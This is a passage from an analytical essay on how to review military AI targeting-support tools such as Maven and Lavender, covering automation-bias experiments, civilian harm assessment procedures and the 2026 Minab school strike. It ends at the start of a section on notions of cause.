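Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated by a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also responded more to information about testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the comparison group's behavior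 barely differed between the two.

Cadets and the public rejected good advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. This result is less secure than it looks, because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so keeping it was not a rejection. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, which is close to the 516 the paper counts. By the same reasoning, a cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would not have counted as biased, although in a targeting cell that wrong target would have gone through. The 8.3% therefore can't simply be subtracted from 100% to get the share of AI errors that cadets caught.

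There are two other reasons not to apply the result to real operations. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst working through a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong in as many conditions as it was right, which gave participants good reason to be wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a tool that is right 90% of the time may therefore be less alert than the cadets.

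The comparison also does not show that military training caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, and the cadets knew more about AI and did better on the practice task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice performance, but the paper does not identify its cause.

In both experiments the AI gave a verdict without reasons. A language model can also give reasons, but these may not help. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to research they cite, the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently.

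### What a review can measure

Reviewers of a real operation can start with the time spent on each decision. They should look at the whole spread, because an average can hide many short reviews. If an analyst spends 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 40 minutes on each of another ten, the average is over four minutes. Very short times are the most informative. If a satellite image takes 15 seconds to load and the analyst approved the target after ten seconds, the analyst did not look at the image. A long time proves less, since the analyst may have been on the phone.

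A log of the sources each analyst opened helps distinguish bias from lack of information, but it doesn't show whether the analyst read or understood them. Opening three reports also adds little if all three derive from the same intercepted phone call. Once analysts learn that someone is counting the sources they open, some will open every file without reading any of them.

Before blaming analysts for dismissing a warning, reviewers have to know how often it was worth heeding. If the software warns of a nearby civilian building for 95% of the targets in a city, analysts will soon click the warning away by habit, and the designer deserves some of the blame. Analysts deserve more of the blame if they dismiss the warning just as fast when it appears for only 2% of targets.

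Written reasons are most useful when the analyst recorded them before the strike. "Confirmed by imagery" can be a real reason or a phrase pasted into many entries, and reviewers can find out which by searching for identical entries. Reasons given after a strike has gone wrong are weaker evidence, because people may be explaining the decision to themselves as much as to the reviewer.

Reviewers can also give the same files to fresh analysts. Suppose one group sees 100 nominations with the tool's scores and approves 95, while another sees the same evidence without the scores and approves 70. The scores are influencing the analysts' decisions, but this doesn't establish which group is right, since the scores may contain real information. If two analysts who both see the score always agree, they may both simply be deferring to it.

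The most direct method is to insert deliberately wrong recommendations into an exercise and measure the share that operators reject. Organisers should plant several kinds of error, such as an old map, a decoy and a phone that has changed hands, because a team that is good at spotting decoys may never check the date of a map. They also need to plant enough errors to estimate the rate precisely. If operators catch 30 of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

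Exercises probably overstate how many errors operators catch, because people behave differently when they know that nobody will die and may be unusually suspicious if they expect a trick. Reviewers should still run the test in an exercise, because someone could bomb a false target planted in a live list. If a unit catches 60% of errors in an exercise but appears to catch only 20% in the field, its analysts evidently know how to find errors, and reviewers should look at workload, fatigue and pressure from above as possible causes.

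### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code.

Without the recording, investigators would have had several witnesses whose accounts agreed. That agreement would have been weak evidence, because the witnesses had been listening to each other's reports during the engagement. Relying on interviews can therefore leave investigators confident in a wrong account even if everyone is honest.

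Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as harmful algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Reviewers cannot tell from the recording alone whether the crew rejected it. Aegis displayed altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. They could have misread those numbers under stress without deciding to distrust the computer. Reviewers of an AI-DSS likewise have to distinguish what the screen showed from what the operator took in.

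### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was. A reviewer who knows that the warehouse held flour will notice the bakers' van in the drone video at once, but the analyst saw it as one of forty vehicles. Knowing that the outcome was good also distorts judgement. Reviewers may fail to question a check that lasted only ten seconds because the building turned out to be full of rockets.

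One remedy is to give independent analysts the file as it stood before the strike, mixed with files from strikes that went well, without telling them which is which. If seven out of ten also approve the warehouse as a target, the original analyst was probably not unusually careless. The method only works if the analysts don't know how the strike turned out, so it will fail for a strike that has been in the news.

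The legal standard also depends on what was known at the time of the decision. In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF says that commanders assess proportionality on the information available before a strike, not on its results in hindsight. That is a fair rule for judging a commander, but it does not apply to the tool. Whether a building was a rocket store is a question of fact, and reviewers should use everything they have learned since the strike to answer it. A review can conclude both that the analyst acted reasonably and that the tool's recommendation was wrong.

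### The approval times alleged for Lavender

In +972 Magazine's investigation of the targeting tool Lavender, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source claims that personnel normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Utrecht University quotes an officer who said he did "dozens of them every day" and had "zero added-value as a human". The reporter, Yuval Abraham, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months this check was the only form of supervision apart from limits on expected civilian deaths.

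If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man, however attentive the officer was. Lack of time would not fully explain such a limited check, since sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. According to the excerpt, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, which describes a policy more than a bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly judges that the military's use of AI tools in the war has been more about speed than accuracy.

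The IDF (2024), in a reply it last updated in October 2026, calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that a person's inclusion can never be the sole basis for an attack. Under the procedures it describes, an analyst checks the target, an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The reply gives no figures for how long analysts' checks took.

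Outsiders have not been able to establish how operators responded to the tool. RUSI notes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document how far the army combined its digital tools with other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that does a first review of the data, but they differ on whether anyone properly analyses the result before it goes to the people who carry out the strike.

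Twenty seconds could be the length of the whole process or of one step in it. Timestamps from everyone who handled a target would show which, and only the IDF could supply them.

### Retraining people or changing the system

Some would retrain operators who responded badly to the tool. Kahn and colleagues argue that what people often blame on the software is more accurately human error, unless procedures tell operators to follow the software uncritically. They take the cadets' results as initial evidence that training can reduce automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which says that personnel should have enough training to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

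Others treat the operator and the tool as one system, which has failed if it approves wrong targets. Dorsey (2025) observes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people often regard a tool's errors as non-critical because they presume human oversight can correct them. If oversight catches only 20% of errors, that presumption is false, which weakens the case for using the tool.

Some remedies do not involve the operator. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the legal debate has concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. Wolf looks for precautions at earlier stages. A force can reconsider which groups it treats as lawful targets, whether software should classify people at all, and which features the software uses. If the software is putting displaced families on the list because they often change phones, removing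 that feature will protect them more reliably than telling analysts to be careful.

Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot missile system accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The accidents were caused in part by failures in the system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft. Established practice had also favoured the automated settings. Better-trained crews might have intervened, but the faulty identification and the habit of relying on it would have remained.

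The two positions can be combined. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who describe agency as distributed between people and machines, also recommend guidance and training. Reviewers can get some idea of what will help by comparing operators who use the same tool under the same conditions. If ten analysts have catch rates from 10% to 90%, the weaker ones can probably learn something from the stronger. If all ten are between 15% and 25%, the problem is more likely to be the interface, the evidence or the pace of work.

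Improving the software will not necessarily reduce the number of wrong targets approved, which equals the number of wrong recommendations multiplied by the share that operators miss. Suppose the tool makes 100 wrong recommendations and operators catch 60, so 40 get through. An update then halves the wrong recommendations to 50, but operators trust the improved tool more and catch only 10. Forty still get through, yet a review that tested only the software would find that its error rate had fallen by half.

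## Finding out what happened to civilians

Recommendation 16 also covers harm to civilians, civilian objects and the natural environment. A review of a tool's outputs and its operators' decisions may show that a strike hit the wrong building but not who was inside.

Battle damage assessment will not show what happened to civilians, because the analysts who do it look for the effect on the target. In the flour warehouse example, they believe the building was a rocket store, so they have no reason to look for the four dead workers under the collapsed roof. A writer with targeting experience writes in The Dispatch's *A Powerful, Implied Indictment in the New York Times* that if a strike seems good and nothing immediately suggests otherwise, the team moves on to the next target and may never learn that it killed civilians.

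Investigators may also be unable to obtain the damage assessment. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes a case in which the assessment was on a classified network that the officials reviewing the incident could not access. In another case, the military had replaced the tool that stored the video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch it.

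### From a report to a finding

The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (DoD Instruction 3000.17, 2023) sets out the US procedure for assessing civilian harm. Under the instruction, commands preparing for a conflict set up a civilian harm assessment cell, whose members have expertise in intelligence, weapons and the region.

The cell starts with information that a US operation may have harmed civilians. This can come from a pilot, an intelligence report, a charity, a newspaper or a relative's social media post. The cell needs a date, a time, a specific location, and some indication that the harm occurred and that a US operation may have caused it. If any of this is missing, the cell should try to get it from the source.

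In the initial review that follows, the cell tries to match the report to a strike. It searches the command's records for operations near that place and time, and checks whether other reports describe the same event. A brother of one of the warehouse workers might name only the district and say that the bomb fell after evening prayers. If the cell searches within 200 metres and 30 minutes of its best guess, it may find nothing and recommend closing the case, but a search within two kilometres and six hours during a heavy campaign may return five strikes and leave the cell unable to tell which one killed the worker. The instruction calls for "appropriately sized" search windows but gives no figures. Without a match, nobody can trace the death to an AI-DSS recommendation.

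After finding a match, assessors who took no part in the strike gather other reasonably available evidence. Video may show people entering the building, and satellite images may show what people used it for. Witnesses can name the dead, and hospital or burial records can confirm the names. The assessors must also consider whether someone is spreading disinformation.

Assessors then decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation caused civilian casualties. This standard is much easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A case meets it if there is reason to believe that US forces killed or injured civilians and the other information gives no greater reason to believe that they did not. Read literally, evenly balanced evidence would be enough, which is slightly less than "more likely than not" suggests. Assessors can reach a finding without imagery,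 and they can give a range if the number of casualties is uncertain. A finding of harm does not imply that anyone broke the law.

In the warehouse case, the brother gives four names, a charity has photographs of two funerals, and the drone video shows nobody entering in the hour before the strike. The video is weak evidence against the brother's account, because the workers could have arrived earlier. The assessors should find that the strike more likely than not killed civilians, and could report between two and four deaths.

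The commander or a delegate then approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. If there are credible signs that a crime caused the harm, the assessors must stop, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

The command must also reopen a case if new information could change the result. In 2025, US Africa Command reassessed an April 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, after civil society organisations sent it information. It had already acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child, and it now acknowledged the death of a teenage boy as well. The case appears in the Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* in 2025. Armed forces should therefore keep an AI-DSS's logs for many years, so that when an old case reopens they can check what the tool recommended.

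The procedure allows a command to assess a series of operations together instead of a single strike. That may be the only practical way to count casualties after weeks of fighting in a city, but reviewers can't use a combined total to judge any single recommendation the system made.

### Direct and indirect harm

Direct harm is death, injury or damage caused by the attack itself, such as by blast, fire or a collapsing wall. Indirect harm occurs when civilians lose something they depend on. A strike on an electricity substation may injure nobody, but if it stops the pumps that supply clean water, people may fall ill weeks later.

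The US definition of civilian harm covers casualties and damage to civilian objects. As a matter of policy, the Pentagon also considers effects on infrastructure and essential services "to the extent practicable". In practice, casualties take priority. Commands must respond to information about possible deaths and injuries, but each commander sets the criteria for assessing damage to buildings. The annual count includes only people whom US operations killed or injured directly.

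The official count for the American strike on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa on 17 April 2025 lists 80 civilians killed and 171 injured. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the port was also an entry point for humanitarian aid. The count does not include people elsewhere in Yemen who may have died because aid did not reach them.

Reviewers can estimate some indirect harm by comparing places. Suppose monthly cases of diarrhoea rise from 40 to 160 in a town where a strike cut power to the water pumps. The war in general may explain part of that increase. If cases rose from 40 to 90 in a similar town that kept its power, a rough estimate of the strike's effect is 120 − 50 = 70 extra cases a month. The less alike the towns are, the less reliable the estimate. Such estimates are useful for reviewing an AI-DSS because a tool can have perfect precision in identifying substations that supply army bases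 while its recommendations cut off a town's water.

### Wrong targets and unexpected deaths

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on the American research organisation CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. It distinguishes misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they believe to be a military target, from collateral damage, in which forces attack a real military target and also harm civilians.

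The US military's attempts to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2008 failed, which CNA attributes to faulty assumptions about how the harm occurred. Misidentification caused about half of the incidents, but the military had assumed that the problem was collateral damage. More precise weapons don't protect civilians who have been mistaken for a target.

The table applies CNA's categories to a review of an AI-DSS.

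| How the harm occurred | Example | What it suggests about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Men loading flour at night look like fighters loading rockets | The identification was wrong, and the tool may have made it |
| Misassociation | A drone follows a militant's white car into a car park and a family's white car out | The first identification was right, but the tracking or handover failed |
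| Foreseen and accepted | The commander expects two deaths beside a real rocket store, and two people die | No sign of an error in the identification or the estimate |
| Unobserved presence | A family is sheltering in the cellar of a real rocket store | The identification was right, but the harm estimate was too low |
| Transient presence | A cyclist rides past just before impact | Little about the nomination, though a warning function may have failed |
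| Unexpected effects | The stored rockets explode and destroy the house next door | The identification was right, but the estimate missed the secondary explosion |

If civilians were harmed because a target was misidentified, reviewers still have to find out whether the error came from the software, an analyst or an informant. If a commander foresaw and accepted the deaths, the identification may have been correct, and the question is whether the attack was proportionate. Lewis and Ilachinski report, however, that most of the harm they observed was unanticipated. Many of those cases would point to a poor estimate of who was nearby or what the weapon would do.

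Reviewers need to compare estimates with death tolls across a series of strikes, because one surprising toll doesn't prove that an estimate was bad. An estimate of two deaths can be reasonable even if six people die. If the estimates for 50 strikes add up to 60 deaths and assessors find 180, the estimates were too low by a factor of three. The 50 strikes must include those that nobody complained about, or the comparison will exaggerate the error. Lewis and Ilachinski note that militaries do not calibrate their collateral damage models against actual results, so commanders may have been relying on the same mistaken figures for years.

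### How much harm official counts miss

Official counts are usually lower than independent ones, sometimes much lower. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US-Led Coalition Admits Killing at Least 800 Civilians by Airstrikes in Syria* reports that the coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged at least 800 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria since 2014. The monitoring group Airwars had counted more than 5,000.

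Both military and outside counts can be wrong. The Pentagon points out that press reports and interviews can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that outside groups lack its operational and intelligence data. Outsiders may not know which country's aircraft dropped a bomb, or whether a man who was killed was a fighter. But outside groups sometimes visit the site and talk to survivors, which the military often does not. In Yemen in 2025, US forces did not visit the site or interview witnesses for any of the three strikes in which they acknowledged civilian casualties. They said this was because the area was contested.

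The Pentagon assessed that its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026). The Costs of War Project at Brown University counted 208 civilians killed and 341 wounded in Yemen during President Trump's second term (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The gap of 55 deaths may narrow, because 15 other incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026.

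The Pentagon's own total of 153 deaths is also uncertain, because its table and the text below it differ on the strike near Saada on 28 April. The table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total uses the table's figure. With the text's figure, it would be 132.

A count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total includes no deaths from US air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The command responsible for Latin America had assessed that none of its operations caused civilian casualties. If targeting software wrongly labels a man as a militant and the assessors accept that label, his death will look like a success for the software and will be left out of the civilian count.

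Legal scholar Oona Hathaway and journalist Azmat Khan studied the military's assessments. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), they argue that those responsible for "mistakes" often escape accountability, despite significant evidence that some of the mistakes were criminally culpable. They also argue that the law makes states responsible for preventing certain mistakes. Khan's earlier investigation of the Pentagon's files, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), found flawed intelligence and faulty targeting. If assessors treat each wrong target as an isolated accident, they may not notice that several came from the same software.

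The files also vary in depth. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the military conducted an "AR 15-6" investigation, which Airwars describes as its most detailed type of review. Most of the more than 1,000 assessments released from the war against Islamic State were shorter.

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. If a force has confirmed 50 incidents, a monitoring group has confirmed 80, and 40 are on both lists, the force has found half of the group's incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, there were about 50 × 80 / 40 = 100 in total. The lists contain 90 different incidents, so about ten are missing from both. This assumes that the lists are independent, but the military receives many of its reports from monitoring groups, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

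Uneven reporting can also distort comparisons between tools. If 60% of harmful strikes are reported in a city with many journalists and 20% in a remote district, a tool used in the district will appear a third as harmful as an equally harmful tool used in the city. The same problem affects any suspension rule based on confirmed deaths.

Incomplete counts can still be useful if the share of harm they miss stays fairly steady. CNA tracked the share of strikes in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. In January 2011 its analysts noticed that this rate was rising for several types of operation and alerted the international force's headquarters, which changed how it operated. The rates then fell. An armed force could do the same for strikes that began with an AI-DSS recommendation if it knew which strikes those were.

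### The February 2024 strikes in Iraq

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States carried out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command (CENTCOM) said Maven had helped to find the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in Iraq from early February. According to The Dallas Express's summary, the victim was a man killed during an air strike.

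Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified the man killed as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him.

When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the command cannot tell which strikes involved AI, finding no indication of AI in this one is very weak evidence that none was used.

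The published finding could fit several different events. Maven might have correctly identified a militia's car while nobody noticed al-Rawi nearby. It might have flagged the wrong car. Or people might have found the car without Maven's help. Maven would have made a serious error only in the second case. The question in Airwars' title is therefore still open, even though the military has accepted that it killed al-Rawi. There is good reason to find out, because Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape.

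The public report is unlikely to show whether decision-support software contributed to civilian harm. According to MilitarySpot's *DoD Releases 2024 Civilian Casualties Report* (2025), the law requires each entry to give the date, the location, the type of operation and the number of people injured or killed. The internal files may not show it either. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments and says that none explored the technology behind the choice of target. The Department of Defense's instruction requires commands to record details such as the munition, the target and the units involved, but the minimum list does not include the software that recommended the target.

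Adding the name and version of the system and a reference number for its output would be a small change. Some of the information already exists. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would have to stay with the target file through to the civilian harm assessment.

### Cuts to the US civilian-protection programme

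The Pentagon adopted a civilian-protection plan in 2022, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the Pentagon had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully implemented any of the objectives by the end of September 2025.

Some of the problems predated the cuts. Only a few commands had exercised their civilian harm assessment cells, and the guidance lacked a standard list of questions for assessors. User testing had shown that a planned database of civilian harm was still unusable.

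In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands in this work. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. As of April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had stopped anyway. The Army had ended funding for the database, the steering committee no longer met, and many specialists had left or moved to other jobs. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) puts the staff cut at about two-thirds, though its figures, from 40 people to nine, amount to more than three-quarters.

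Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the Pentagon was complying with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a special compliance plan and said the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy and gives the centre specific tasks. The inspector general's argument is stronger, because an office can have staff and still be unable to do its job. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that the cuts made military missions riskier, partly because misidentified targets waste munitions.

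The inspector general concluded only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, but critics went further. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that it was already breaking the law. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash".

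Acknowledged civilian deaths rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025, but US forces also bombed Yemen much more heavily in 2025, so the rise doesn't prove that the cuts caused more harm. The cuts' effect on investigations is easier to see. The Intercept reports that the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Lack of access to Iran is an obstacle, but the Pentagon's standard allows a finding without a site visit, and its assessors made three such findings for Yemen.

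DoD Instruction 3000.17 was still in force in August 2026, according to Thompson and colleagues. Colby expected a review of the policy to finish by 31 December 2026.

The Pentagon has begun to use AI in this work. Thompson and colleagues say it has replaced human analysts with AI assessments, and The Intercept (2026) also linked the staff cuts to the arrival of these assessments. Neither account establishes how accurate the assessments are. Software could plausibly help to search social media in several languages, find duplicate reports and match them to strikes. But it could also repeat the mistake that led to the strike. If the targeting tool and the assessment tool both use a map that shows a school as a barracks, the assessment tool may count the dead as soldiers.

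The Pentagon could test such software on old cases with good evidence. US assessors, who had witness interviews and site visits, found that a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, had killed eight civilians and injured 14. Testers could give the software only the video, imagery and intelligence reports from that operation and others like it, then see how many of the known casualties it detected.

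## The Minab school strike and the question of cause

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning classes. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets at the time, and people have argued since about whether the software helped cause the deaths.

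### The strike and the dead

Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the attack at first. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. The evidence now points firmly to the United States. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that no other country in the war fires Tomahawks, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*).

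The school stood at the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Counts of the dead differ, even among Iranian officials. Shalev gives the figures from Minab's prosecutor and the UN mission, and Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives those from state media. The lowest number, 58, comes from Iran Prism, an unsigned and partisan website, which says the human rights group Hengaw had confirmed that many victims by name after three weeks.

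| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Hengaw, named victims only | 58 | – |

Hengaw's figure is a minimum because it covers only the people the group had identified by then. Iran Prism treats the gap as a sign that the Iranian government inflated the toll. The UN mission's later count makes it unlikely that the total was inflated, but Reuters attributes the mission's rounded figures to Iranian officials, so the count may not be fully independent of theirs. However, the state media figure of 168 children looks too high. The prosecutor's own list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of the stated total.

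### From an old label to an approved strike

The Pentagon has published no findings, so the account of how the school became a target depends mostly on unnamed officials. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, describes a US target database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. In this account, the United States had classified the building as a naval facility, and the label stayed in place after the building became a school. An automated replacement for the database is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing faults.

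In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The satellite imagery was also old. The New York Times put its age at seven years, according to The Decoder. Amnesty International found that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016, so an image from 2019 should have shown it. If both reports are right, newer images were not strictly necessary to see that the school was separate. Someone had to compare the image on file with an earlier one, and the result had to reach the database.

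Cohen also reports that critical databases marked the intelligence on potential targets in Iran as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings when they approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. This is the most serious claim in the account, and it rests on sources whom nobody outside CNN can question.

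At least two later checks could have caught the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Human reviewers would also normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison in Minab.

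Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The basis for the recommendation is unknown. Maven might have taken the site from the old list, moved it up that list, or found it separately in newer data. It is also unknown whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on Maven's screen or only in the databases behind it.

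According to Reuters, the UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit easily with the explanation that the strike resulted from an old target list, but both could be true if the list supplied the location and the intelligence made the strike seem urgent. In that case, the review would also have to trace the bad or unverified intelligence about the commander, which may have nothing to do with the target database.

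Finally, someone approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is an informed guess, but it agrees with CNN's account and Cooper's statements about how his command works. The public does not know who approved the target, how long they looked at it or what information they had.

### The argument that people were to blame

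In Albergotti's article of 18 March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists.

They start from the premise that the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that people select in advance, and that it was probably on a list Central Command had compiled over decades. This is likely, given the age of the label. But the sources were describing how the United States usually selects such targets, so the article's statement that the compound "would have been" a deliberate target is an inference from normal practice.

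They add that people compile these lists and military lawyers scrutinise them, while AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. This convincingly explains the label, which described the site as it was before the wall went up, whereas Project Maven began only in 2017. It explains the strike less convincingly, because Albergotti notes that Maven can suggest and help rank targets. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, says US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in this operation.

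The next premise is that analysts missed subtle changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The information was easy to find, since Reuters turned up the school in Iranian business listings. The Los Angeles Times investigation found, however, that one analyst did notice the changes in the images. People were still at fault, partly for failing to connect two computer systems.

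According to the article, the people who reviewed the target just before the strike had outdated information and so had little reason to doubt it. CNN's reporting contradicts this, since a warning that the intelligence was severely out of date is a reason for doubt. If CNN is right, the commanders who approved the strike deserve more of the blame than Albergotti's sources gave them, and the analysts deserve less.

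The sources' last premise is that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can process far more information than people can and an internet search could have prevented the disaster. That may be true of software set up to run that search, but Maven was in use that day and the missiles still hit the school. Maven may have lacked the information, it may not have been configured to search, or the search may have failed. The premise supports using AI to check targets in future, but the AI already in use may still have made things worse.

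Even if all these premises were true, the conclusion that people and not AI were to blame would do little to help reviewers decide whether to keep a tool. Software cannot deserve blame, so the conclusion would hold for any strike with any tool. Reviewers need to know what the tool contributed, and they can find that it contributed a great deal without excusing anyone.

### The argument that reliance on AI contributed

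In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The summary's headline overstates AI's role, since AI is one of four factors.

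The reasoning appears to be that Maven recommended the site, people relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours, and fewer civilian protection specialists were left to question the result. An analyst who had spent those hours on the target might have found the school.

The strength of this argument depends on what analysts used to do in those hours. Maven also matches targets with aircraft and munitions, which used to be slow work. If the software saved time only on fuel and weapons, analysts lost no chance to notice the school's new walls and separate entrance. But the loss was serious if the software replaced an analyst who would have compared pictures of the building.

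There is also less independent evidence than the amount of coverage suggests, because Erfan, EconoTimes and other outlets repeat Bloomberg's reporting. Still, where Bloomberg's account conflicts with Semafor's, Bloomberg's is probably better informed, because its sources had taken part in the inquiry and spoke after months of work on it. Semafor's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, and many of them were explaining how targeting normally works.

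The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both say that the data were old and that people failed to correct them, but they differ on whether Maven changed how carefully people looked.

### Three notions of cause

Someone who claims that AI caused the strike could mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

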